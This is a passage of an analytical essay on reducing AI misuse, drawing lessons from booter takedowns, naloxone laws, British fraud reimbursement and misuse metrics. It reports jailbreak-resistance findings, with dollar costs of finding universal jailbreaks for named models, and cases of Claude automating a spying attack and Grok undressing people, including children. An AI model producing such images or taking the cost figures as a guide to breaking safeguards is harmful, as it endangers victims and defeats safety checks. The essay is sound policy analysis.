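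Technical skill and the number of techniques an account used, both traditional signs of a dangerous hacker, were only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A state-sponsored spying operation scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. It stood out because its operators had set up Claude to carry out many stages of the attack with little human help. Accounts that used the model for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, though some of that gap may arise because the score already counts the model's contribution and the damage.

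Doctors test a severity score by following patients to see whether those with high scores get sicker. Guru and colleagues scored the accounts but did not report what the users did after the ban. A developer would have to record how many users in each grade came back, how soon, and what they did next to know whether the grades are useful for planning.

### What happens after a takedown

Nobody has published that kind of follow-up for AI accounts, but researchers have done it for websites called booters. A booter lets customers with no technical skill flood someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working, for as little as a few dollars a month. Customers include teenagers who want to knock opponents out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Police in several countries have repeatedly seized these websites and arrested their operators.

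Booters are unusually easy to study because researchers can count attacks without the offenders' help. Many attacks bounce traffic off badly configured computers, so researchers set up decoys that look like these computers and record who is being attacked. The decoys register an attack whichever booter launched it, which means that a customer's attacks are still counted after they switch to another site.

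*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of these records, plus the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign that began in December 2022.

| Action | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
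| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | Not applicable |

Police action may not fully explain the falls. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual drops in the data and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. Attacks also often fall around Christmas, when two of the operations took place, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit. However, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found a temporary fall after the December 2018 seizures, using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. The pattern across countries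 is also consistent with a police effect. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell significantly in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia, and attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Of the 48 booters that lost their addresses in December 2022, 25 returned, half of those within 19 hours. Many used nearly the same name and gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned, including nine that police had already seized once. The first round of seizures may have driven out the less committed operators and left those hardest to discourage.

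### Where the customers went

The reopened sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, but the decoys showed that attacks had recovered within about six weeks. Customers had probably found other booters or other ways to attack. If the police had measured only the reopened sites, they could have mistaken the drop in visitors for a lasting success. A developer that bans a scam group and then checks only its own service could make the same mistake.

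Even so, attacks did fall, so displacement must have taken time and been incomplete for a while. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, which suggests that many customers knew of only one booter. Small booters also struggled with the rush of new customers, and some stopped working properly. A ban can likewise do some good if moving to another model takes offenders time or gives them worse results.

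Displacement can also change the market. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the business. Collier and colleagues saw an advantage in this, since taking down that one booter would then do more damage. After the 2022 seizures, the two largest booters survived but did not take over the others' customers, and small new booters made up the difference. Some booters probably also switched to attacks that the decoys could not detect, because from March 2019 the booters' own totals kept growing while the decoys recorded a flatter trend.

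### Adverts for people who have not started

The British search adverts described earlier were meant to reduce demand for attacks rather than the supply. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing while the adverts ran, from late December 2017 to June 2018. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly deterred new customers, because many young people had believed that booters were more or less legal. Existing customers seem to have carried on, which would explain why attacks stopped growing but did not fall. British attacks began to rise again a couple of months after the campaign ended. Other European countries later ran similar adverts, with mixed short-term results.

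So the effect of the adverts also wore off, but they were cheap enough to run all the time. Refusals that explain the law would cost even less, and a model could give one to every new user who asks for help with an attack.

### How much enforcement is enough?

If the effect of a takedown fades, its value depends on how often police repeat it. Suppose that each takedown brings attacks down to half their normal level, and that the reduction then fades with a half-life of six weeks. Attacks are 50% below normal on the first day, 25% below after six weeks and 12.5% below after twelve. If k is the number of half-lives between one takedown and the next, the average reduction is

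0.5 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) / (0.69 × k)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With one takedown a year, k is about 8.7 and average activity falls by about 8%. With one every twelve weeks, k is 2 and the average falls by about 27%. Police would be doing a little over four times as much work for a little over three times the benefit, because each takedown arrives before the last one has completely worn off. Even a takedown every four weeks would lower the average by only 40%.

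Since only k matters, making the effect last twice as long has the same benefit as doing takedowns twice as often. If the effect has a half-life of twelve weeks, one takedown a year would lower average activity by 16%. A developer may find it cheaper to make the effect last longer than to ban more often. It could do this by continuing to look for a group it has just removed, or by telling other companies quickly enough that the group cannot move to them.

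The real figures are less encouraging than the example. A 32% fall that lasts ten weeks, as in December 2018, averages out to about 6% over a year, and a 30% fall that lasts six weeks averages out to about 3.5%. The example also assumes that every takedown works as well as the last, but the May 2023 operation was less effective than the one before it. Yearly averages do understate the value of good timing, though. Booter attacks tend to rise in school holidays, so a takedown just before a holiday can prevent more attacks than the same takedown in a quiet month.

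In the Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *Taking Down Booters* (2025), Vu and colleagues say the aim of policing booters is to stop the market from ever feeling stable. They do not expect police to eliminate booters, and would count it as a win if teenagers stopped using them casually, even if committed criminals continued. There are some signs of this on the hacking forum they studied, where people were much less likely than five years earlier to say that booters were legal or that police ignored them.

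### Offenders are not patients

The biggest weakness in comparing AI misuse to chronic disease is that a scammer wants the opposite of what the developer wants. Most people with diabetes want to stay well, so they come to appointments and report what they eat. Some treatments, though, work on people who never asked for them. McLellan and colleagues describe a study of 4,000 people who injected drugs and had come for an HIV test, not for treatment. Researchers randomly gave some of them three sessions of counselling. Six months later, 20% of that group were injecting, compared with 45% of those who had only the test. In another trial, people on probation who also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of heroin, used opiates 70% less than people on ordinary probation.

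Those people, however, stood to gain from stopping. A teenager who buys attacks out of boredom may too, since he could end up with a criminal record over a game. Counselling is unlikely to interest the owner of a scam compound, who has no such reason to stop.

Offenders also try to stay off the register. Patients give the clinic their real names, but banned users can open new accounts with another email address and a borrowed payment card. Developers then have to recognise them by other clues, such as their device, payment details or way of working. Amateurs may be fairly easy to recognise, since only about 2% of visits to the seized booters came through a known proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a network built for anonymity. Professional criminals and spies are much more careful, so a register will tend to catch the people who do the least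 damage.

Mistakes on such a register would hurt innocent people. Several people can share an internet address, as Vu and colleagues note about their own data, and families share computers and bank cards. A clinic that confuses two patients can usually sort it out at the next appointment, but someone a developer wrongly links to a banned scammer may have every new account closed without explanation. To limit the damage, the developer could monitor accounts with weak matches more closely instead of banning them, delete old entries and let people appeal.

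Finally, people who misuse AI can learn from a developer's responses, whereas high blood pressure can't learn from treatment. Booter operators seem to have learned from the first round of site seizures. The median time between registering a new address and having a working site fell from eight hours after that round to two hours after the second, although there were too few sites for a reliable statistical test. A developer that responds to every returning group in the same way gives those groups practice at getting around the response.

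## Limiting the damage after misuse succeeds

Naloxone is used after prevention has failed, when someone has taken too much heroin or fentanyl and their breathing has slowed or stopped. It pushes the opioid off its receptors in the brain, and breathing usually returns within minutes. Naloxone does not treat addiction, and it can wear off before the opioid does, so the person may stop breathing again. Someone else has to be there with a dose, because people who are overdosing can rarely treat themselves.

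Some scams and fake images will get past every safeguard, and their victims will need help afterwards. American law already gives platforms 48 hours after a request to remove sexual images shared without consent, and British banks must repay most people whom criminals trick into transferring money. There is little evidence yet on whether the American law works. The British rule appears to have reduced the fraud it covers, probably because it made banks pay for losses they could help prevent, but some of that fraud seems to have moved elsewhere.

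### Does naloxone encourage drug use?

By 2017, 51 American jurisdictions had laws to make naloxone easier to get, often by legally protecting the doctors who supply it and the bystanders who use it. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* cites population studies in which such laws reduced overdose deaths by 9% to 14%. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* also supports wider access through standing orders, which let pharmacists supply the drug without a personal prescription.

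The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee reached a much less favourable conclusion. They compared states that passed naloxone laws at different times and found that opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose, while deaths did not fall overall. They attribute this to moral hazard, a form of risk compensation.

Their figures have other possible explanations. Someone whom naloxone saves in March can overdose again in June, which adds to the emergency visits even if nobody has become more reckless. Helpers are also trained to call an ambulance, so an overdose that would once have ended in a death at home may now lead to a hospital visit. And states passed many of these laws while fentanyl was spreading, a problem that also affects Packham's study of needle exchanges. *How do naloxone-based interventions work to reduce overdose deaths* adds that research on moral hazard has not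 explained under what circumstances the effect would occur.

*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* lends Doleac and Mukherjee some support, however. It found that deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine rose after states adopted several opioid policies, including naloxone laws, and suggests that users had switched to illicit drugs. That explanation makes sense for the policies that restricted prescription opioids, but naloxone laws did not restrict them. Naloxone also does not reverse cocaine overdoses, so the rise in cocaine deaths may have had another cause, such as fentanyl in the cocaine supply.

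Any fall in deaths across a whole population already includes the effect of any extra risks people take. On balance, the evidence suggests a modest benefit, and most of the specialists in *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* expected the same from laws that work through pharmacies. They pointed out that naloxone can be expensive at pharmacies and that community programmes are more likely to reach the people at highest risk.

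### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats remedies as part of AI policy. It describes a chain of five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Refusals, filters and bans act on the first two steps by changing what AI systems can do and who can use them. Adaptation takes the available AI as given and acts on the last three.

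The main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among its files so that they are less useful to a criminal who steals them anyway.

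| | Sexual images made without consent | Impersonation fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Criminal penalties for publishing them | Checks that stop criminals opening bank accounts |
| Defend | Blocking known images at upload | Warnings and payment delays |
| Remedy | Removing images already online | Recovering the money or repaying the victim |

Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance rather than remedy, even though it comes after the crime, because its main purpose is to discourage future offenders. Requiring banks to repay victims can also help prevent future harm, because it gives banks a reason to protect other customers as well as compensating those who have already lost money.

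Bernardi and colleagues also describe a three-step cycle for adapting to AI, in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response and puts it into effect, then starts again as the technology changes. They call the capacity to adapt "resilience". They do not test any of the measures they list, but Britain has gone through something like this cycle with bank fraud. It began with a voluntary code, under which banks repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most banks outside the code repaid far less. A compulsory rule followed in October 2024, then an independent evaluation. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

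### Removing sexual images

An AI image generator can turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. Once the image is online, the victim mostly wants it removed before more people see it. Hays Post (2026) reprinted advice from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, that directs victims to StopNCII, a free service.

The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer. Software on the device calculates a fingerprint, a string of characters that represents the image, and sends only that to StopNCII, so nobody there has to see the image. The victim does not have to find every copy, because participating companies look for matches on their services and can remove them or block new uploads.

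Fingerprinting works better for leaked photographs than for AI fakes. The system can often recognise a picture after small changes such as resizing, but somebody with an image generator can make a new fake of the same person with a different fingerprint. The victim also needs a copy of the picture, and may not know that a fake exists until other people have seen it. Companies outside the scheme do not check for matches.

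The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI fakes. It also requires platforms to remove them, and known copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. When the removal requirement took effect in May 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims how to complain if a platform misses the deadline. These steps show that the FTC is paying attention, but they don't show how many images platforms remove in time.

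A 48-hour removal deadline helps less when people view the image quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all viewing happens in the first 12 hours, half of the rest in the next 12, and so on. If the victim reports the image immediately and the platform takes the full 48 hours, 94% of the viewing happens before removal. Removal after six hours would prevent 71% of all viewing. If each halving took a week instead of 12 hours, removal after 48 hours would prevent 82%. A picture that classmates pass around a school probably spreads more like the first case. A shorter deadline would help there, but it would also give platforms less time to notice false requests aimed at lawful pictures.

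Removal cannot make people forget what they saw or delete the copies on their phones. The victim also loses time and suffers distress, because somebody has to find the picture and report it. The platform pays for the staff and software, and it can stop the same picture from returning, so some of the expense falls on a company able to prevent further harm. But the company whose model made the picture pays nothing under the removal duty unless it also runs the platform.

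Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was undressing people in photographs, including children, when users of the social network X asked it to. Musk said that anyone using Grok this way would face consequences, and police arrested several people for using it to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X. Victims have sued xAI, arguing that it should be liable for the images, and by July xAI had itself sued a user, according to Techdirt. Punishing users may deter some of them, but xAI can change which images Grok produces for everyone. If the victims win, xAI will have to pay for the harm, and it is the company best placed to prevent more of these images.

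### Stopping a payment in time

Impersonation fraud leaves little time to prevent the loss. A criminal posing as a bank's security team may persuade a customer to move savings into a "safe account". The transfer can arrive almost immediately, and the criminal then moves the money through other accounts. In Britain, a transfer that a victim is deceived into making is called an authorised push payment (APP). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims.

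It is therefore much better to stop the payment before it leaves. Banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, show warnings and hold some suspicious transfers while a specialist talks to the customer. Bank staff call this "breaking the spell". A delay helps because these scams depend on urgency.

One bank branch did this without any software in April 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work came in about a demand for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men. The call came in time to protect the second payment but not the first.

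Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £67.9 million in 2024 and £55.5 million in 2025. Most of that fall came before repayment became compulsory. UK Finance attributes it to public campaigns and to warnings during payment, but did not test the effect of either.

The same methods work less well when the victim knows whom they are paying and trusts them. Someone who believes in a fake investment adviser will often ignore a warning, and the name on the account may match. Investment scam losses rose 40% in 2025 to £221.5 million, the highest on record. Romance scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments each, often starting with small ones that looked normal. The fake romances and gold trading run from Poipet are frauds of this kind.

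Delays also inconvenience honest customers. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and saw no clear sign that people were making fewer transfers. It did not put a price on the inconvenience.

### Making banks repay victims

Since October 2024, a British bank has usually had to repay an eligible fraud victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. It can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse if the customer did not take enough care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The bank that received the stolen money pays half of the reimbursement. Receiving banks generally paid nothing before, so they had less reason to look for accounts that criminals were using.

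In the rule's first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money in eligible claims, according to the PSR (2026). Many losses fall outside the rule, including transfers abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Across all the British transfer fraud that Frontier Economics measured, the share repaid rose from 54% to 65%.

The value of this fraud also fell by £73 million a year, or about 21%, from its 2023 level. Banks that had received the most fraud relative to the payments they handled improved most. The five with the worst records cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the best records cut theirs by more than 23%. This would be expected if the prospect of paying changed the banks' behaviour, though unusually high fraud rates also tend to fall on their own.

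Interviews are better evidence that the rule helped. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said its chief executive ordered a review of fraud controls because of the new liability. The firm began holding risky payments, monitoring incoming money more closely and giving clearer warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. But the rule applied to the whole market at once, so there were no exempt banks to compare against.

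UK Finance's figures show losses from authorised payment fraud rising by 19% in 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise in the first half of 2026. These figures seem to contradict the evaluation, but much of the difference comes from when scams are counted. UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. UK Finance also includes businesses and transfers abroad.

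Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, to make its comparison consistent, but this leaves out many investment and romance scams. UK Finance objects that those types are increasing significantly. Both sets of figures can be right if fraud that victims notice quickly is falling while fraud that takes longer to notice is rising. But old scams will eventually stop producing new claims, so if losses keep growing through 2027, the evaluation's conclusion will look much weaker.

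### Did customers become careless?

Naloxone might make people less careful with drugs, and a guarantee of repayment could likewise make them less careful with their transfers. Frontier Economics found no evidence that the guarantee had this effect. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, and only 0.5% because the customer had invented the fraud.

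Those figures are a weak test. Banks said the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless, so the rejection rate may stay low however careless customers are. A few banks also suspected more invented claims than they could prove.

More importantly, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the reimbursement policy existed, so most could not have been relying on it. The PSR (2025) found that around half of the victims who were not repaid had never asked for their money back, mostly because they did not know they could. Telling more people about the policy would help those victims and would better test whether it makes customers careless.

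The effect will probably stay small, because the chance of repayment gives people little reason to risk being scammed. A customer who sends money to a scammer still has to make a claim, which may be refused or paid with a deduction. Repayment also leaves much of the harm in place. In the regulator's survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects, which can include shame and a loss of trust in other people.

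### Who can prevent the next fraud

Repaying victims moves the loss to the banks, while the criminal keeps the money. Total losses fall only if the banks then prevent more fraud. The banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and on running the scheme. Subtracting that from the £73 million reduction in losses leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million.

If the rule pushed fraud abroad, most of that gain could disappear. Transfer scams that sent consumers' money abroad, where the rule does not apply, grew from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that growth, and scams that take longer to report fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but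 the financial case depends heavily on how much fraud moved abroad, which nobody has measured.

Banks can prevent some future frauds, so it makes sense for them to pay something. But UK Finance estimates that 66% of transfer fraud cases start online and 17% by phone or text, and the rule does not make technology or phone companies contribute. Banks would benefit financially from sharing the cost, but there is also some evidence that platforms could do more. In a trial, one large platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts when it used information from UK Finance.

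AI developers do not pay either, and it would be harder to make them. A victim rarely knows whether a scammer used a model to write a message, let alone which one, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot ban the scammer afterwards. But if a bank or the police trace a fraud to a hosted model and report it, the developer could stop that account and look for others like it. Charging a developer that ignored such a report would put the cost on a company able to act, without making it pay every time a thief used its model to translate something.

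## Measuring a problem that will not reach zero

The apparent trend in British transfer fraud depends partly on the date assigned to each scam, even though banks know when money has left an account. AI developers have less information about misuse. They can most easily publish the number of accounts they banned, but that number can rise while misuse falls. They can get better estimates by sampling conversations, testing their own detection and using reports from victims, but all of these methods cost money and none gives a complete count.

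### Lower blood sugar and more deaths

A surrogate measure is an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. Doctors who treat diabetes use HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, because blood test results come back within days, while a heart attack may be ten years away. People with high blood sugar have more heart disease, so lowering their blood sugar to normal seemed likely to prevent heart attacks.

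ACCORD, a North American trial that reported in 2008, tested this. Researchers randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes to an intensive target (an HbA1c below 6%) or a standard one (7.0% to 7.9%). The intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group 7.5%, so by the surrogate measure the treatment was working. But 257 people in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The intensive group had slightly fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined (352 against 371), but chance could easily explain that difference. The organisers stopped the intensive treatment early because of the deaths.

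The treatment had effects besides lowering blood sugar. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that 16.2% of the intensive group had severe episodes of low blood sugar, compared with 5.1% of the standard group. More of the intensive group also gained over 10 kg. Nobody has established which of these effects, if any, caused the extra deaths. In another large trial, ADVANCE, the intensive group also reached 6.4%, but deaths did not increase. The final readings alone would not have shown this difference between the trials. ADVANCE's patients had started at 7.2%, while ACCORD's had started at 8.1% and had further to fall.

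Some researchers dispute that intensive treatment caused harm. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis of ACCORD, adjusts for patients who switched treatment and concludes that intensive treatment protected patients. That adjustment depends on a model of why people switched, whereas the original comparison relies only on random assignment. I trust the original more, though its result was barely statistically significant.

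### Paying doctors by indicator

Paying people according to a surrogate measure creates another problem, because they may improve what gets recorded without improving much else. In 2004 Britain began paying general practices according to more than 150 indicators, such as whether they had checked the feet of patients with diabetes. The payments made up 20% to 25% of a practice's income.

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its earlier trend one year after payments began, but only 0.7 points above it after three years. Blood pressure control and similar measures of patients' health hardly changed. When payments for some indicators stopped, the median fell 10.7 points below trend after one year and 12.8 after three. For complicated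 tasks such as foot checks, the three-year drop was 46 points.

Scotland ended financial incentives for primary care doctors in 2016 but kept collecting the data, while England continued to pay, so researchers could compare the two. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* reports that 10 of 16 indicators had worsened relative to England after three years. The largest falls were in complicated tasks that doctors recorded with a tick box, and flu vaccination did not change, which suggests that part of the loss was in the recording. Some doctors may have kept checking patients' feet, for example, but stopped ticking the box. However, control of blood pressure and blood sugar also got worse, which is harder to explain by a change in recording.

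Dropping the indicators did less damage where another scheme replaced them. In one part of east London, 29 of 36 practices chose to swap the national scheme for a broader local one, without financial penalty. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found only a small drop in their scores the following year.

A government that rewarded AI companies for banning accounts would probably get more bans in the first year, but it would not learn much about whether fewer people were losing money.

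### Counting bans and removals

Some measures of AI misuse measure harm much more directly than others. Inputs are the developer's actions, such as bans and refusals. Resistance is the expert time or money needed to defeat the safeguards. Exposure is the share of activity that is abusive. Outcomes are the money people lose and the injuries they suffer.

Social media companies have for years published how much they remove, but removal counts alone don't show whether the underlying problem is growing. Facebook removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, up from 9.6 million in the first, but it did not attribute the increase to more hate speech, according to AdExchanger's *The Amount Of Hate Speech Facebook Found On Its Platform Doubled*. In a more recent case, the problem may have grown along with the removals. Facebook's owner, Meta (2026), acted against 692 million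 fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimates that the share of fake accounts among Facebook's daily users rose from 4% to 5% over the same period.

Anthropic's count of 832 banned hacking accounts has the same limitation, because nobody knows how many hackers the company missed. Counts by outsiders have a different bias. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, had collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses by October 2025. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used it to study how AI causes harm, but warns that it depends on journalists and so overrepresents cases that attract attention. Some entries also combine several related cases. The database is useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, but a rise in entries may only mean that newspapers have become more interested in AI.

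### The price of defeating safeguards

AISI's finding that experts needed 40 times as long to break a newer system is a measure of resistance. FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures it in dollars and compares companies. FAR.AI's researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions, covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks among other dangers. They estimated how much someone using their tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

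The researchers found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one cost less than $300 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. For Grok, an attack that worked in every area tested cost $58, and one for cyber attacks alone cost $24.

An attacker can choose among models, so the lowest price matters more than the average. If Claude and GPT became ten times as expensive to break, the average would rise sharply, but an attacker could still break Grok for $58. The model's ability also matters, since a model that is cheap to break is less dangerous if it gives poor advice.

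*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes its ranking as a floor rather than a certificate of safety. The researchers did not try every attack, and their prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. An expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some of the models. Resistance to jailbreaks also does nothing to prevent misuse that triggers no safeguard, such as the Cambodian scammers' requests for translation.

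### How a low average hides harm

Large platforms publish an estimate of exposure that they call prevalence. Meta samples content and has reviewers label the violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Because the company does not draw the samples from what its filters caught, a better filter doesn't raise the figure as it would raise a count of removals. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the increase partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its own efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes.

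Measured prevalence still depends on the people who label the samples. Later in 2025 the figures for nudity and violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes the rise largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and labelled samples, so users may have seen no more of either than before.

The average also leaves out who sees the material. Suppose 0.09% of what people view is violent. If everyone sees the same amount, a person who views 1,000 posts a week will see about one violent post. If one user in 100 sees all of it, 9% of what that user sees is violent, but the published figure is still 0.09%. The harm from fake nudes is even more concentrated. A picture that 30 classmates look at may be the worst thing that has happened to the girl in it, but it adds almost nothing to a platform's prevalence.

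Card fraud can be concentrated in a small share of spending. Online purchases from overseas merchants account for 3% of Australian card spending and 52% of the fraud on Australian cards, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. The fraud rate per dollar is therefore about 35 times as high for these purchases as for the rest of card spending. A bank that looked only at the average rate for all spending would not see where to put its effort.

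An AI developer could publish the share of conversations that involve misuse or the share of accounts responsible for it. The two figures can differ widely because one automated scam account may hold thousands of conversations, so it would help to publish both.

The controls also affect honest users. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of Facebook's removals and 92% of Instagram's were correct at the end of June 2026, so roughly one in 12 was a mistake. Companies should publish this figure, but it can improve for a bad reason. When Meta announced a fall in its errors, Social Media Today pointed out that a company that enforces its rules less will make fewer mistakes and let more harmful content through.

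### Money lost

The card industry measures fraud losses as a share of spending. Fraud cost it $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, or 6.43 cents for every $100 spent, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023* gives 6.58 cents for that year and 6.81 cents for 2022. The industry does not expect to eliminate fraud and treats a slow decline as success.

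The fraud rate and total losses can move in opposite directions. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, projects losses of $48.5 billion in 2034 on much higher spending, or about 5.7 cents per $100. Each payment would be safer, but criminals would take $15 billion a year more than they do now. In Europe, fraud stayed at roughly 0.002% of the value of all payments while losses grew from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses*. A shopper deciding whether to use a card needs the rate, but the number of fraud investigators a government should hire depends on the total.

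A good card fraud figure can also leave out fraud that has moved elsewhere. British losses from unauthorised fraud, in which the victim does not approve the payment, fell 5% to £703.4 million in 2025. Losses from transfers that victims made themselves rose by more, so total losses rose 4% to £1.28 billion, as FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reported.

UK Finance counted 4.06 million fraud cases in 2025, but each case is a card or account, so a person with two stolen cards counts twice. It also says that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p in every £1 attempted. The £1.68 billion would grow if criminals tried more often, so a bank could report record prevention in a year when its customers lost more than ever.

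The first official figures to identify AI are in the FBI's report on 2025, which SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) summarises. Victims linked 22,364 complaints to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion total. The share was 7% for investment fraud.

Those shares depend on what victims noticed. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. A victim who still trusts the investment adviser is unlikely to have realized that a model wrote the adviser's messages. SecureWorld therefore calls the $893 million a floor. That is probably right for losses to fraud that involved AI, but AI may have caused less than that, because many of the same criminals would have written their own messages without it.

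The average AI-linked complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. About 70% of the AI-linked losses came from investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't establish that AI makes scams more lucrative, though it may. Comparisons with 2026 will also be difficult, because part of any increase will come from victims who have learned to recognise a cloned voice.

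### Counting posts and measuring influence

Influence campaigns leave no record of losses, and counting what they publish instead can be misleading, as it would have been for two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026.

The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to improve articles attributed to seven invented journalists. It placed nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. It also produced a large volume of social media comments in English and Persian, but few people liked or answered them, and they had almost no effect.

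The Russian campaign ran a sham research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence*, describes a fake recording that the campaign released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. This one clip got further than all the Iranian comments, and the Bolivian government issued a denial.

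OpenAI rates influence campaigns on a six-point scale of how far their messages spread beyond the accounts that posted them. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Few others have scored above 2. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five campaigns OpenAI reported, in May 2024, scored above 2.

The scale measures reach, which is closer to effect than a count of posts but still not the same thing. The denial from La Paz shows that officials worried about the rumour, but not how many people believed it or whether anyone changed their mind about the government. To find that out, somebody would have had to survey residents who had heard the clip and similar residents who had not.

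Ratings can also rest on weak evidence. OpenAI had rated an earlier campaign aimed at Africa a 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI (2025) looked again, the campaign's main X account had 172 followers. Its YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that people had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

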